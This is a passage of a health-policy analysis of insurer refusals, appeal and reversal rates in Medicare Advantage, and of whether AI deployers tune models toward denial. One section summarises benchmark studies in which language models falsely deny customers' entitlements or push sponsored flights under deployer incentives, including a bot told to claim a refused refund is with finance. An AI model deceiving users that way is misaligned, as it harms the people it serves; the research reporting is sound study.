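The files of reversed cases can show whether missing paperwork explains the reversals. If the appeal reviewer had the same pages as the first reviewer and came to the opposite conclusion, late documents can't be the reason. The appeal reviewer may still have been more generous, or the insurer may have conceded a case it thought it could win. Yaver proposed requiring insurers to record the reason for each reversal, but this would help identify such cases only if staff recorded concessions honestly.

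We can also compare deployers that use the same model. If naviHealth's system refused 10% of requests at one insurer and 20% at another, the model alone would not explain the difference. But the second insurer's patients might be less ill, or its hospitals might send worse records. An auditor would therefore need to compare similar patients or, better, run the same files through both insurers' settings.

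### The outcome test

Economists use the outcome test to infer a decision-maker's standard from how often its decisions turn out to be wrong. Researchers have used it to look for racial bias in police searches of cars.

Let *p* be the chance, given everything in the file, that the rules entitle a patient to care. A decision-maker who gives a wrongful refusal the weight *R* and a wrongful approval the weight *A* will refuse when *pR* is less than (1 − *p*)*A*, which means when:

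*p* < *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If both errors count equally, the decision-maker refuses whenever *p*, the probability that approval is correct, is below 50%, and about half of the refusals just below that threshold will be wrongful. If a wrongful approval counts three times as much as a wrongful refusal, the threshold rises to 75%, and about three-quarters of the refusals just below it will be wrongful. The error rate among the closest refusals therefore shows how the decision-maker weighted the two errors. An insurer that gave extra weight to wrongful approvals of expensive stays would have a higher error rate near the threshold for those stays than for cheap ones, even if the coverage rules don't consider cost.

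*A Test of Racial Bias in Capital Sentencing* (Alesina and La Ferrara, 2014) applies this idea to reversed death sentences in the United States. In its model, courts try to minimise a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, and a court is biased if its weights depend on race. Every death sentence is appealed automatically, so the selection problem that affects insurance appeals doesn't arise. Alesina and La Ferrara started from existing data on appeals between 1973 and 1995 and added the victims' race case by case.

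Higher courts found serious error in 68% of the death sentences that went through full review, according to earlier research described in the working-paper version of Alesina and La Ferrara (2011). That figure could not show whether race had played a part, so Alesina and La Ferrara compared reversal rates by the race of both defendant and victim. For minority defendants, federal courts, the last stage of appeal, reversed 37.5% of the sentences that reached them when the victim was white and 28.4% when the victim was not. State high courts, the first stage, reversed 37.7% and 34.7%. The gap came from Southern states, where it was 15.5 percentage points at the last stage.

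Such comparisons are difficult because the test requires the error rate for cases at the decision threshold, and the data usually give only an average over all cases. Suppose an insurer refuses every request with less than a 50% chance of being payable, whichever hospital sends it. Of 100 refused requests from one hospital, 80 have a 5% chance of being payable and 20 have a 45% chance, so about 13 refusals are wrongful. At another hospital, 20 have a 5% chance and 80 have a 45% chance, so about 37 are wrongful. The average error rates differ by a factor of nearly three, although the insurer applied the same standard to both hospitals.

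Alesina and La Ferrara accept this point, and say that comparing minority defendants with white defendants would prove nothing by itself, because the two groups may differ in the strength of the evidence or the quality of their lawyers. They assume instead that, among defendants of one race, these hidden differences don't vary with the victim's race. If the system is unbiased, ranking the error rates by the victim's race should then give the same order for minority and white defendants. They found a different order for white defendants, whose sentences were reversed more often when the victim was not white. But that gap was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a change of order is weaker than the evidence for the gap among minority defendants.

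The test also depends on how the higher courts treat appeals. If they shared the trial courts' bias to a lesser degree, the test would understate that bias. If they went out of their way to help minority defendants who had killed white victims, the test would overstate it. The researchers checked for this second possibility by comparing left-leaning and right-leaning judges, and found the same pattern in both groups. The result doesn't show whether the police, the prosecutor or the court introduced the bias. Insurance reversals have a similar limit, because a refusal passes through a doctor's office, a contractor's software and a reviewer before it reaches the patient.

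Unlike a court, an insurer whose software scores requests has a record of how close each refusal was. If the threshold were 60, an auditor could take a random sample of refused requests that scored 55 to 59 and have doctors decide how many were payable. This would measure the error rate just below the threshold without relying on appeals. If managers then raised the threshold to 75, repeating the audit with requests that scored 70 to 74 would show how the change had affected people just short of approval.

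### Why a low reversal rate doesn't clear a deployer

Under the formula for the gain from refusing, an insurer has no reason to want a high reversal rate. An insurer whose appeal reviewers are as strict as its first reviewers keeps more money and looks better in the published statistics.

The June 2024 figures show how misleading it can be to compare reversal rates. The last column applies the formula to KFF's average payments of $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital, again with $500 per appeal.

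| Type of care | Refused, per 100 requests | Reversal rate | Reversed, per 100 requests | Gain from refusing a payable request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12 | 95% | 2.1 | $13,200 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54 | 43% | 7.2 | $20,600 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65 | 36% | 8.4 | $37,200 |

Insurers reversed four times as many refusals per 100 requests for long-term care hospitals as for nursing facilities, although the reversal rate was much lower. They also had nearly three times as much to gain from each wrongful refusal of a hospital request. This doesn't show that they tuned their decisions about long-term care hospitals, because doctors may request that kind of care too readily, in which case many of the refusals were correct. But the 36% reversal rate doesn't justify investigating only nursing facility refusals.

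### Changing only the instructions

The cleanest test would keep the model and the cases fixed and change only the deployer's settings. An auditor could run 1,000 past requests for care through an insurer's system with its actual settings, and again with neutral ones. If the system refused 120 requests with the actual settings and 80 with the neutral ones, the settings would account for the difference, apart from any randomness in the model's answers. Doctors would then need to review only the requests that had different outcomes in the two runs, to see whether the stricter settings had led the system to refuse care that patients were entitled to under the rules.

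Researchers have run experiments of this type on language models, mostly in customer service. The closest match is *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026). Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, covers 18 models and 112 cases in eight areas, including refunds, security deposits and health-insurance claims. In 64 of the cases, a written rule entitles the customer to what they ask for. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about whether the customer is entitled, and the researchers score only cases where it answers correctly. This largely rules out model error as an explanation for a later false denial.

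The model then talks to a simulated customer under one of three sets of instructions. The control gives it no reason to refuse. The second tells it privately that the company would prefer to avoid paying, but doesn't mention lying. The third tells it to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. The table shows how often five of the models made false claims. The control figures are averages over all customers, and the others are for customers who began with little trust in the model.

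| Model | Control | Business incentive only | Told to deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5% | 31.8% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1% | 53.1% | 85.9% |

Across all 18 models, the average was about 24% with the incentive alone and 69% with the instruction to deny. The control rate never exceeded 2.1% in the 16 models for which it was reported. The deployer's words made a very large difference to some models and almost none to others. The incentive-only results are hard to classify as tuning or error, because a manager who tells a chatbot that refunds are expensive may not expect it to invent a refund policy. A manager who learns that it does and leaves the wording in place is at least tolerating the error.

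*KnownLieBench* measures lies, but an insurer can refuse a valid claim without lying. The instruction to deny came with a deceptive role and worked examples, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the instruction alone. Another model judged the conversations and agreed with human reviewers about 93% of the time on a sample. The cases involve simple yes-or-no entitlements, which the models nearly always got right when asked neutrally. Lies would be harder to distinguish from mistakes on realistic medical claims, where *InsClaimBench* found much lower accuracy.

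In tests of the 11 models that lied most, simulated customers who began with little trust detected 72% of the lies told under the business incentive, while those who began with high trust detected 32%. The exact figures may not carry over to people. But someone who believes a false reason for a refusal is unlikely to appeal, and a refusal that nobody appeals is missing from the reversal rate. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a test in which the customer may not learn of the refusal at all. The company's policy rules out the refund, and the deployer tells its support bot to say that the request is with the finance department, although nobody has sent it there.

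A model's behaviour is nevertheless an unreliable guide to its instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend one of two flights, after a prompt that gently favoured airlines paying the booking company a commission. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much. The researchers then told models to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Most models changed their recommendations in the expected direction. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer, and Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning recommended the sponsored flight less often under all three instructions. An outsider who saw only GPT-5.1's recommendations under the customer-only instruction could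 easily have concluded that the deployer had told it to put the company first.

An auditor would need the deployer's exact settings and the exact version of the model. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment on twelve models and found that small technical choices changed the results by tens of percentage points. In one early run, the model that judged the answers had too little room to finish its reasoning, so the share of sponsored recommendations was measured at 4.7% instead of around 65%. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with the roughly 71% implied by the original study, possibly because OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name.

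Maier and colleagues also tested whether customers could protect themselves. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations from ten open-weight models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. This is encouraging for people who book flights through a chatbot, but a patient whose insurer runs her file through a model has no chance to make such a request.

### What developers allow deployers to ask

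Companies that build language models publish rules about which instructions their models should follow. Anthropic's rules let deployers, which it calls "operators", restrict what its Claude models do without giving a reason, as long as a legitimate business might plausibly have one. But in *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say operators may not use Claude "to actively work against the very users it's interacting with". Whatever the operator wants, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. It should not deceive them in ways that could cause real harm, or help to break consumer protection law at their expense. The bot told to say that a refused refund was with the finance department would break these rules if it obeyed. Anthropic warns that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

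OpenAI's "chain of command" puts its own rules first, then the instructions of the developer (its usual word for the deployer), then those of the user. According to a summary by OpenAI, developers and users can override most of its guidelines, within limits set by its highest-level rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) adds that nobody should use its models to facilitate critical and high-severity harms, such as acts of violence. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI defends following instructions even where some people would disagree with the result. It argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey by their own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone.

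Such rules are better suited to preventing a lie in a conversation than a strict threshold in a claims office. Anthropic's document defines a user as someone who takes part in the conversation, which excludes a patient whose file Claude only processes. Claude should still consider her interests and refuse instructions that would cause significant harm to third parties, but the detailed list of protections is written for users. An instruction to recommend approval only for scores of 75 or more also looks like an ordinary business decision. To recognise it as tuning, Claude would need the information that Medicare's rules entitle most patients who score between 60 and 75 to coverage, and the deployer decides whether to provide it.

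## Published appeal statistics and what they show

Outsiders rarely see an insurer's settings, so most public argument about automated refusals relies on counts of refusals, appeals and reversals. Medicare Advantage has the longest run of such counts. In late 2007, its insurers reversed more than half of the prior authorization refusals that patients and doctors appealed. They reversed 75% of appealed refusals of all kinds in 2014–2016, and more than 80% of appealed prior authorization refusals in every year from 2019 to 2024. Because reversal rates have long been high at many companies, a high rate alone doesn't distinguish one insurer from the others.

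### Three counts of one programme

The 75% comes from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018), which also cites the 2007 figure. Between 2014 and 2016, insurers decided about 863,000 appeals, reversing 607,000 refusals fully and 42,000 partly. But these reversals were only 0.6% of the 101 million refusals they had issued.

The 75% figure mainly reflects disputes over paying doctors or hospitals for care that patients had already received, which made up 82% of the reversals. The other 18% concerned prior authorization, where approval is requested before care is given. In 2016, insurers refused about 36 million requests for payment and one million for prior authorization, so prior authorization accounted for under 3% of refusals but nearly a fifth of reversals.

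KFF's figures cover only prior authorization. In 2024, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of those they received. About 470,000 of those refusals (11.5%) were appealed, and insurers reversed about 380,000 of the appealed refusals (80.7%).

The appeal rate was only 7.5% in 2019 and had risen by 2024. If people had appealed only their strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the reversal rate should have dropped. It stayed above 80%, so the additional appeals must have succeeded nearly as often as the others. This suggests that many refusals that could have been overturned went unappealed in 2019, and probably that many still do. The inference assumes that insurers refused much the same kinds of request in both years and judged appeals by the same standard.

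A federal rule now requires insurers to post some appeal figures on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gathers the figures for 2025, the first year reported. The largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals. The rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care, where private insurers cover people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance.

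| Figures | Refusals counted | Appeal rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG, 2014–2016 | Prior authorization and payment | 1.1% | 75% |
| KFF, 2024 | Prior authorization | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| KFF, from insurers' websites, 2025 | Non-urgent prior authorization at six large insurers | Not published | 67% |

The difference between 80.7% and 67% doesn't show that insurers became less willing to reverse their decisions. The 2025 figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, which probably include many from patients waiting in hospital for a place in another facility. KFF also weighted each insurer by its number of members, because the insurers had published percentages without the underlying counts.

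The weighting could matter a good deal. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One decides 10,000 appeals and reverses 90%, and the other decides 1,000 and reverses 40%. Together they reverse about 85% of their appeals, but the average of their reversal rates, weighted by membership, is 65%.

Without an appeal rate, nobody can calculate the minimum share of wrongful refusals from the 2025 figures. KFF adds that an insurer reporting a reversal rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

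Reversal rates also vary widely between companies, which the averages don't show. In 2024, they ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser, which mostly operates its own hospitals, to 95.5% at Centene. HHS OIG found an even wider range in 2016, from 0% to 100%, among the 320 contracts with at least 50 appeals. (An insurer may hold several contracts with Medicare.) The median was 77%, and 76 contracts, almost a quarter, had reversal rates above 90%. A rate of 90%, like the one alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, was therefore fairly common.

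Refusal rates can mislead too. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests in 2024 and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so both issued about 13 refusals per 100 members. Centene received 2.9 requests per member and refused 12.3% of them, or about 36 per 100 members. It also reversed nearly every refusal that people appealed. Together, these figures make Centene a good candidate for an audit, although KFF's data don't show which services it refused or why.

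### One month at 19 insurers

HHS OIG's two June 2026 reports are more useful because they separate the types of care. LeadingAge and other provider groups had asked for the inquiry, arguing that figures for all prior authorization obscured what happened to patients leaving hospital. The inspectors examined requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers that together covered 86% of Medicare Advantage members.

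The table compares all 19 insurers with UnitedHealth's own plans and with its subsidiary naviHealth.

| Type of care | Refused, all 19 | Refused, UnitedHealth | Refused, naviHealth | Appealed, all 19 | Reversed, all 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 12.9% | 14% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 66% | 68% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 71% | 73% | 36% | 36% |

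UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS, the three largest insurers, refused requests for hospital rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals much more often than the other 16 insurers. The others refused an average of 41% of requests for rehabilitation and 42% for long-term care hospitals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Refusal rates for long-term care hospitals ranged from 8% at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's insurer to 80% at CVS. For nursing facilities, they ranged from 0.4% to 23%.

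Some insurers' reversal rates are based on few cases. According to Healthcare Brew's *Medicare Advantage organizations are denying some post-acute care at high rates*, insurers reversed 1,406 of 3,295 appealed refusals for rehabilitation and 272 of 754 for long-term care hospitals. The long-term care hospital appeals averaged 40 per insurer, so an insurer's rate could be extreme by chance, particularly at the smaller companies.

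UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility refusals that were appealed. Healthcare Dive reports that the company received 42% of all such appeals and largely drove the overall reversal rate of 95%. The other 18 insurers must together have reversed about 92% for the overall rate to be that high, so appeals for this type of care nearly always succeeded even outside UnitedHealth.

naviHealth refused 14% of the nursing-facility requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers deciding for themselves and 9% for other contractors. It handled half of all requests, so it issued about 58% of all refusals. Insurers reversed 97% of its appealed refusals. If patients appealed its refusals about as often as others, insurers reversed about 92% of the other appealed refusals. On these figures, naviHealth differed from other decision-makers more in how often it refused requests than in how often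 insurers reversed its refusals on appeal.

The 97% reversal rate covers only refusals that were appealed, so it doesn't support LeadingAge's conclusion that the contractors' algorithms get decisions wrong that often. NaviHealth refused about 140 of every 1,000 nursing-facility requests it received. At an 18% appeal rate, about 25 of those refusals reached appeal, and insurers reversed about 24. Known reversals therefore came to 2.4% of naviHealth's decisions and about 17% of its refusals. There may have been many more errors among the refusals that nobody appealed, but the 97% doesn't show how many. The inspectors' figures also don't separate refusals that software recommended from those that a nurse or doctor made alone.

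The inspectors found another gap, which does not depend on appeals. Insurers and their contractors refused skilled nursing care to 40% of people who already lived in a nursing home, but to 11% of everyone else. In a letter asking UnitedHealthcare to explain its practices, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that naviHealth's refusal rate for these residents was nearly 50% higher than that of other Medicare Advantage insurers.

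LeadingAge reports that some insurers justified treating residents differently by saying that they could return to their nursing home and have occasional nursing visits or outpatient therapy there. Others said that some residents, such as those with severe cognitive impairment, couldn't participate meaningfully in daily therapy. Somebody adopted these rules of thumb, so random error and missing pages are poor explanations for the gap. Acting on the first reason also saves the insurer money. Medicare Rights Center quotes the inspectors as saying that insurers have a financial incentive to approve a lower level of care, such as home health services. Of all the June 2024 findings, this one looks most like a deliberate policy. Establishing whether it was tuning would require checking the refused residents' files to see how many were entitled to the care under Medicare's rules.

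### Missing documents

The insurers' association, AHIP, attributes many reversals to documents that doctors' offices left out of the original request. HHS OIG had acknowledged in 2018 that this happens. For example, some insurers pay for treatment outside their network only if a doctor inside it referred the patient. If the request arrives without the referral, the insurer is correct to refuse it based on the documents it has, and it pays when the referral is supplied on appeal.

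This explanation fits nursing facilities better than the 95% might suggest. Insurers approve 88% of requests for them. If nearly every complete request is approved, the refused 12% will mostly be incomplete, and most of those will succeed once someone supplies the missing documents. Insurers refuse more than half of requests for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, presumably more often on medical grounds, so new documents would help fewer patients. If AHIP is right, the reversal rate should therefore be very high for nursing facilities and lower for the other two, which is what the inspectors found.

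Missing paperwork is a weaker explanation for the differences between insurers. Humana refused 54% of rehabilitation requests and CVS 51%, but Humana reversed 14% of its appealed refusals and CVS more than 80%. Hospitals commonly deal with several insurers, using the same staff and the same medical records. For paperwork to explain the gap, hospitals would have to send much worse files to CVS, or CVS would have to refuse incomplete files that Humana completes with a phone call. The second possibility is realistic, but it would make CVS partly responsible for the missing paperwork.

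Medicare does expect insurers to seek missing information before they refuse a request. According to the 2018 report, CMS auditors cited 79 of 140 contracts in 2015 for refusing requests inappropriately. In 67 of the 79, the insurer had decided without taking proper steps to get the information it lacked. The audits show that when documents are missing, both sides are often at fault. However, they are more than ten years old and don't show how many patients were affected.

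AHIP also points to waste, Connole reports, citing a 2018 HHS OIG estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that was not reasonable and necessary. If hospitals still request rehabilitation too freely, many of the refusals are correct. That possibility is a good reason not to treat a 54% refusal rate as proof of misconduct, but it doesn't explain why insurers later reversed 1,406 of those refusals.

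A third objection is that the figures are old. Insurers promised to reform prior authorization in June 2025, a year after the requests that the inspectors studied. Mary Beth Donahue of the Better Medicare Alliance told Healthcare Dive that insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations. Fewer requirements should mean fewer refusals, but the number dropped doesn't show whether insurers now decide the remaining requests more accurately. Jeannie Fuglesten Biniek, who works on Medicare policy at KFF, told Healthcare Brew that the pledge followed a series of similar promises, and that insurers don't usually publish their reasons for refusing. Until insurers publish those reasons, AHIP's explanation will be plausible for nursing facilities, but no one will be able to measure it.

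### Conceding to avoid an outside ruling

KFF's alternative explanation is that insurers reverse denials on appeal to keep cases away from the independent reviewer and protect their star ratings. If this incentive matters, insurers should reverse themselves more often in Medicare Advantage than in markets without the incentive.

KFF found that insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, where upheld refusals go to an outside reviewer automatically, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal marketplace, where they don't. These markets cover different patients and services, so a comparison within one company is more informative. In 2025 Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage and 54% in the marketplace. But UnitedHealth reversed 81% in Medicaid, where the other insurers that KFF examined reversed between 22% and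 48%. An insurer can evidently have a high reversal rate without the threat of automatic review.

The June 2024 figures also fit the idea. Medicare rates plans on the share of cases they lose before the independent reviewer, so losing a cheap case hurts the rating as much as losing an expensive one, but defending an expensive refusal can save much more money. An insurer weighing its rating against those savings would concede nursing-facility cases, worth about $16,000 each, and fight over long-term care hospital cases, worth about $43,000. The reversal rates fall in that order: 95% for nursing facilities, 43% for rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. The pattern is sharpest at CVS, where the rates are more than 80% for rehabilitation and 10% for long-term care hospitals. However, we'd see the same order if doctors were more inclined to request the most expensive care for patients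 who didn't qualify.

UnitedHealth's 99.7% reversal rate for nursing-facility appeals is hard to explain unless nearly all the appeals were valid or the company granted them with little regard to merit. Suppose that one in 20 had no merit, even with all the new documents. That would be 50 of every 1,000 appeals, but UnitedHealth upheld only three refusals per 1,000, so its reviewers would have rejected at most 6% of the appeals without merit.

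According to KFF, HHS OIG has suggested that the prospect of outside review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to look closely at their denials on the first appeal. If so, their reversals are careful corrections, and are better evidence that the first decision was wrong than reversals elsewhere. If insurers instead concede to get rid of cases, the reversals are hardly evidence at all. Both explanations involve the same incentive and fit the same published percentage. Doctors could distinguish between them by reading a random sample of the reversed files, because under the first explanation nearly all of those patients would qualify under Medicare's rules.

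### Faults, settings and contractors

Borderline cases can't account for the nursing-facility figures, but they could account for a good part of the 43% and 36%.

It is much harder to distinguish between errors the model made, errors the deployer tolerated, and deliberate tuning. Appeal figures leave out wrongful approvals. The inspectors also looked at only one month, so nobody can use their data to check whether refusals rose after the software or the threshold changed.

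It seems unlikely, though, that UnitedHealth was unaware of any fault, at least by 2024. Its refusal rate for nursing facilities was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, according to the senators' letter. The company issued the 99.7% of reversals itself, so it had the numbers. A company that saw those reversals and changed nothing was tolerating errors only if most of the reversals corrected errors, rather than being concessions or the result of late paperwork. UnitedHealth's reversal rate in 2022 would help show how long it had the warning, but the senators asked for yearly figures only from 2023 onwards.

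When naviHealth refuses a request, the insurer that hired it decides the appeal, so a 97% reversal rate could also mean that naviHealth applies stricter criteria than its clients do. An insurer might find this convenient, because it saves money on the 82% of refusals that nobody appeals while its own reviewers look generous on the rest, but the difference in criteria might equally be an oversight.

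For-profit plans refused 13% of nursing-facility requests, compared with 8% for non-profit plans. The gap is consistent with tuning, but the two kinds of plan may serve different regions, hospitals and patients. Healthcare Dive reports that the inspectors said their data can't establish whether refusals were inappropriate.

The most useful missing figure is naviHealth's refusal rate for similar patients at each insurer that hires it. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation remains open. This year CMS is testing how to collect data by plan and service, and according to KFF, it expects to require all plans to report these data in 2027.

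The inspectors made a similar request in 2018, when they told CMS to look more closely at insurers with extremely high reversal rates or extremely low appeal rates and find out the reasons. CMS agreed, and HHS OIG marked the recommendation as implemented in August 2024. Two months earlier, UnitedHealth was reversing 99.7% of its nursing-facility refusals that were appealed. LeadingAge reports that the inspectors now plan to read a sample of case files on care after a hospital stay, much as they did for their 2022 audit.

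### What outside reviewers decided

Reversals by people outside the insurer avoid the problem of concessions. HHS OIG's 2018 report has the fullest figures for each stage of appeal.

| Who decided, 2014–2016 | Decisions | Reversed, wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer | 863,217 | 75.2% |
| Quality improvement organisations | 259,926 | 25.8% |
| Independent review entity | 115,987 | 9.9% |
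| Administrative law judges | 4,292 | 27.1% |
| Medicare Appeals Council | 266 | 23.3% |

Over three years, insurers reversed 649,000 of their own refusals, about 57 for every one of the 11,456 that the independent review entity reversed. The entity's 9.9% reversal rate covers only the refusals insurers chose to defend, because they had already reversed three-quarters of the cases.

The quality improvement organisations found for the patient in 25.8% of the fast appeals they handled in those years. This figure is more informative because fast appeals skip the insurer's reconsideration, so the organisations see whatever patients choose to contest. The rate fell from 30.3% in 2014 to 22.6% in 2016.

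Because the two kinds of appeal concern different issues, we can't conclude that insurers' true error rate on appealed prior authorization is also about 25%. A patient in a nursing facility contests the date coverage ends, often under a tight deadline and without new evidence, whereas most of the insurers' reversals concerned bills. Still, the difference between 75% and 26% should make us cautious about treating the insurers' own reversals as equivalent to an outsider's.

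Judges reversed a larger share of cases than the independent review entity did, even though the cases they heard had already failed at least once. Selection probably explains this, because people had to believe in their case enough to spend more time taking it to a judge. Patients and providers lost about 297,000 cases before the two kinds of outside reviewer, and judges decided 4,292, or roughly one for every 70 losses. The judges' 27% reversal rate therefore comes from a small group of cases and is weak evidence about the cases that stopped earlier.

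The independent review entity's reversal rate fell from 11.0% in 2014 to 9.2% in 2016. The Commonwealth Fund also found a decline, with the rates for nursing home care, home health, clinic services and inpatient hospital care falling to a third of their earlier levels or lower, in at least one case to less than a quarter. It names the star rating as one possible cause. That explanation would fit with insurers conceding more of their weak cases.

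### Decisions made mainly by people

Traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for only a few services, offers a comparison without the insurers' profit motive. CMS denied 27.6% of prior authorization requests in the 2022 fiscal year, while Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.4% in 2022. People appealed 6.4% of CMS's denials, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded, according to KFF. More than 80% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage.

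The services are too different to show that profit explains the gap in reversal rates. Traditional Medicare requires prior authorization mostly where it suspects overuse, including for non-emergency ambulance rides, certain medical equipment, and procedures that are often cosmetic, such as eyelid surgery. Even within that list, reversal rates ranged from 22.2% for hospital outpatient services to 63.9% for equipment and supplies. With the same payer and no profit from refusing, the type of service alone changed the rate by more than 40 points. A comparison between two insurers that cover different mixes of care could easily be off by as much.

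High reversal rates, such as the 2007 figure of more than half, also predate the current generation of prediction software. Judges in US disability hearings and British benefit tribunals have long reversed a large share of decisions that officials made from a file. These judges usually hear the claimant in person and often see medical evidence that the official never had, so their reversals may reflect a fuller hearing more than a careless first decision.

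So a high reversal rate doesn't imply that software made the refusals. Managers can also push human reviewers towards refusal through quotas and supervision, and the appeal figures would look much the same as if they had raised a threshold in software. Automation mainly makes such a choice take effect faster and more evenly, because a raised threshold applies to every request from the next morning, while reviewers will differ in how closely they follow a new target.

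### Online platforms

Online platforms, where software removes posts and suspends accounts, receive far more appeals against automated decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how many complaints they received about such decisions and how many they reversed. It also requires them to describe their use of automated moderation and estimate its error rate. If a platform publishes the number of removals and restorations for the same kind of decision, outsiders can calculate a minimum for wrongful removals. They can't do this with the percentages on US insurers' websites.

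However, a platform that restores a post usually loses almost nothing, while an insurer that reverses a nursing-facility refusal pays for the stay. Appealing to a platform may also take the user only a few clicks. With less at stake on both sides, we expect more appeals from people with weak cases and more reversals made without much thought. A platform also has less direct reason to tune its system towards removal, because deleting a post doesn't save it $16,000. It may still set a low threshold for removal to avoid penalties for leaving illegal material online, or to spend less on human moderators.

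Users in the EU whose complaint a platform rejects can go to a certified out-of-court body, whose rulings don't bind the platform. Some rulings are default decisions, in which the body finds for the user without judging the removal because the platform didn't respond or didn't send the disputed material. Suppose a body closes 100 disputes. It decides 60 by default and examines the other 40, finding for the user in 20 of them. Its reversal rate is 80%, although the platform was wrong in only half the cases examined. The 60 defaults show that the platform didn't cooperate, which may deserve criticism or a penalty, but they don't show whether its software made the right decision.

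## Why few people appeal and who is missing from the figures

A refusal enters the appeal figures only if a patient or doctor receives the notice, understands it, thinks it worth contesting, files in time, and persists until someone decides the appeal. People drop out at every step, often for reasons unrelated to whether the refusal was right.

### From the notice to a decision

Many people have trouble understanding the notice itself. KFF (2023) surveyed 3,605 insured adults, and 30% said they found it hard to understand the statements in which insurers explain what they will pay, as did 45% of those who answered in Spanish. Only 40% knew they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an outside medical expert if their insurer refused to cover care they thought they needed. 51% weren't sure, and 9% believed they had no such right. People with Medicare knew more about their rights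 than others, but most didn't know which agency to contact.

People who understand a refusal may see no point in contesting it. *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, from the Commonwealth Fund, reports a 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults under 65. Only about half of those whose insurer had denied them coverage challenged the decision, and many of the others thought a challenge would make no difference. TechTarget reported that, among people in an earlier Commonwealth Fund survey who didn't appeal, 45% didn't know they could, 40% weren't sure whom to contact, and 23% didn't have time.

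Waiting for an appeal decision can also be expensive. Among people who challenged a prior authorization refusal and had received an answer, nearly 80% waited at least two weeks for it. Some people in the foundation's focus groups said their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors in the meantime. A man called Oscar, whose insurer wouldn't pay for laboratory tests, paid the bill because he was busy and worried about his credit. The sums are larger in a nursing facility. KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Surprise* describes a patient, Patricia Maynard, who would have to pay if she stayed after her coverage ended. Her facility charged an average of $415 a day without insurance.

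A doctor's office can take over much of the work of an appeal if it has the staff. Miranda Yaver, who proposed that insurers give reasons for reversals, says in the Center for Health Journalism's *Q&A* (2026) that large academic medical centres have them, while doctors in small practices often do the paperwork themselves. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appeals cost about half the revenue at stake. At that cost, a hospital that wins half its appeals only breaks even, so it has good reason to leave many wrongful refusals unchallenged.

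The survey figure of about half is far higher than the 11.5% appeal rate for Medicare Advantage prior authorization in 2024. Much of the gap may come from what counts as an appeal. In KFF's survey, 78% of people with an insurance problem did something about it, such as phoning the insurer, but only 10% filed a formal appeal. A refusal that an insurer withdraws after a phone call may never appear in the official count. People may also forget small refusals, and those who answer long surveys may be unusually willing to deal with paperwork. The highest response rate among the three samples in the Commonwealth Fund's *New Survey* (2026) was 14.4%.

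### Income, health and education

Yaver surveyed 1,340 adults and conducted 110 interviews for *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024). She found that poorer people were less likely to appeal, and so were people who underestimated how often appeals succeed. In the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*, she reports that the likelihood of appealing fell by three percentage points for every $25,000 drop in household income. Someone with a household income of $25,000 was therefore nine points less likely to appeal than someone with a household income of $100,000.

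Michal Horný, Alex Hoagland and their team used insurance records, not people's memories, to examine 51,299 refused claims from 2017–2019. The claims were all from privately insured adults and mostly for routine services, according to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden from Health Insurance Claim Denials* (2025). The table combines their findings with Yaver's.

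| Group | Contest refusals | Succeed when they do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with low incomes | Less often | Less often | UMass Amherst |
| Racial and ethnic minorities | Less often | More often | UMass Amherst |
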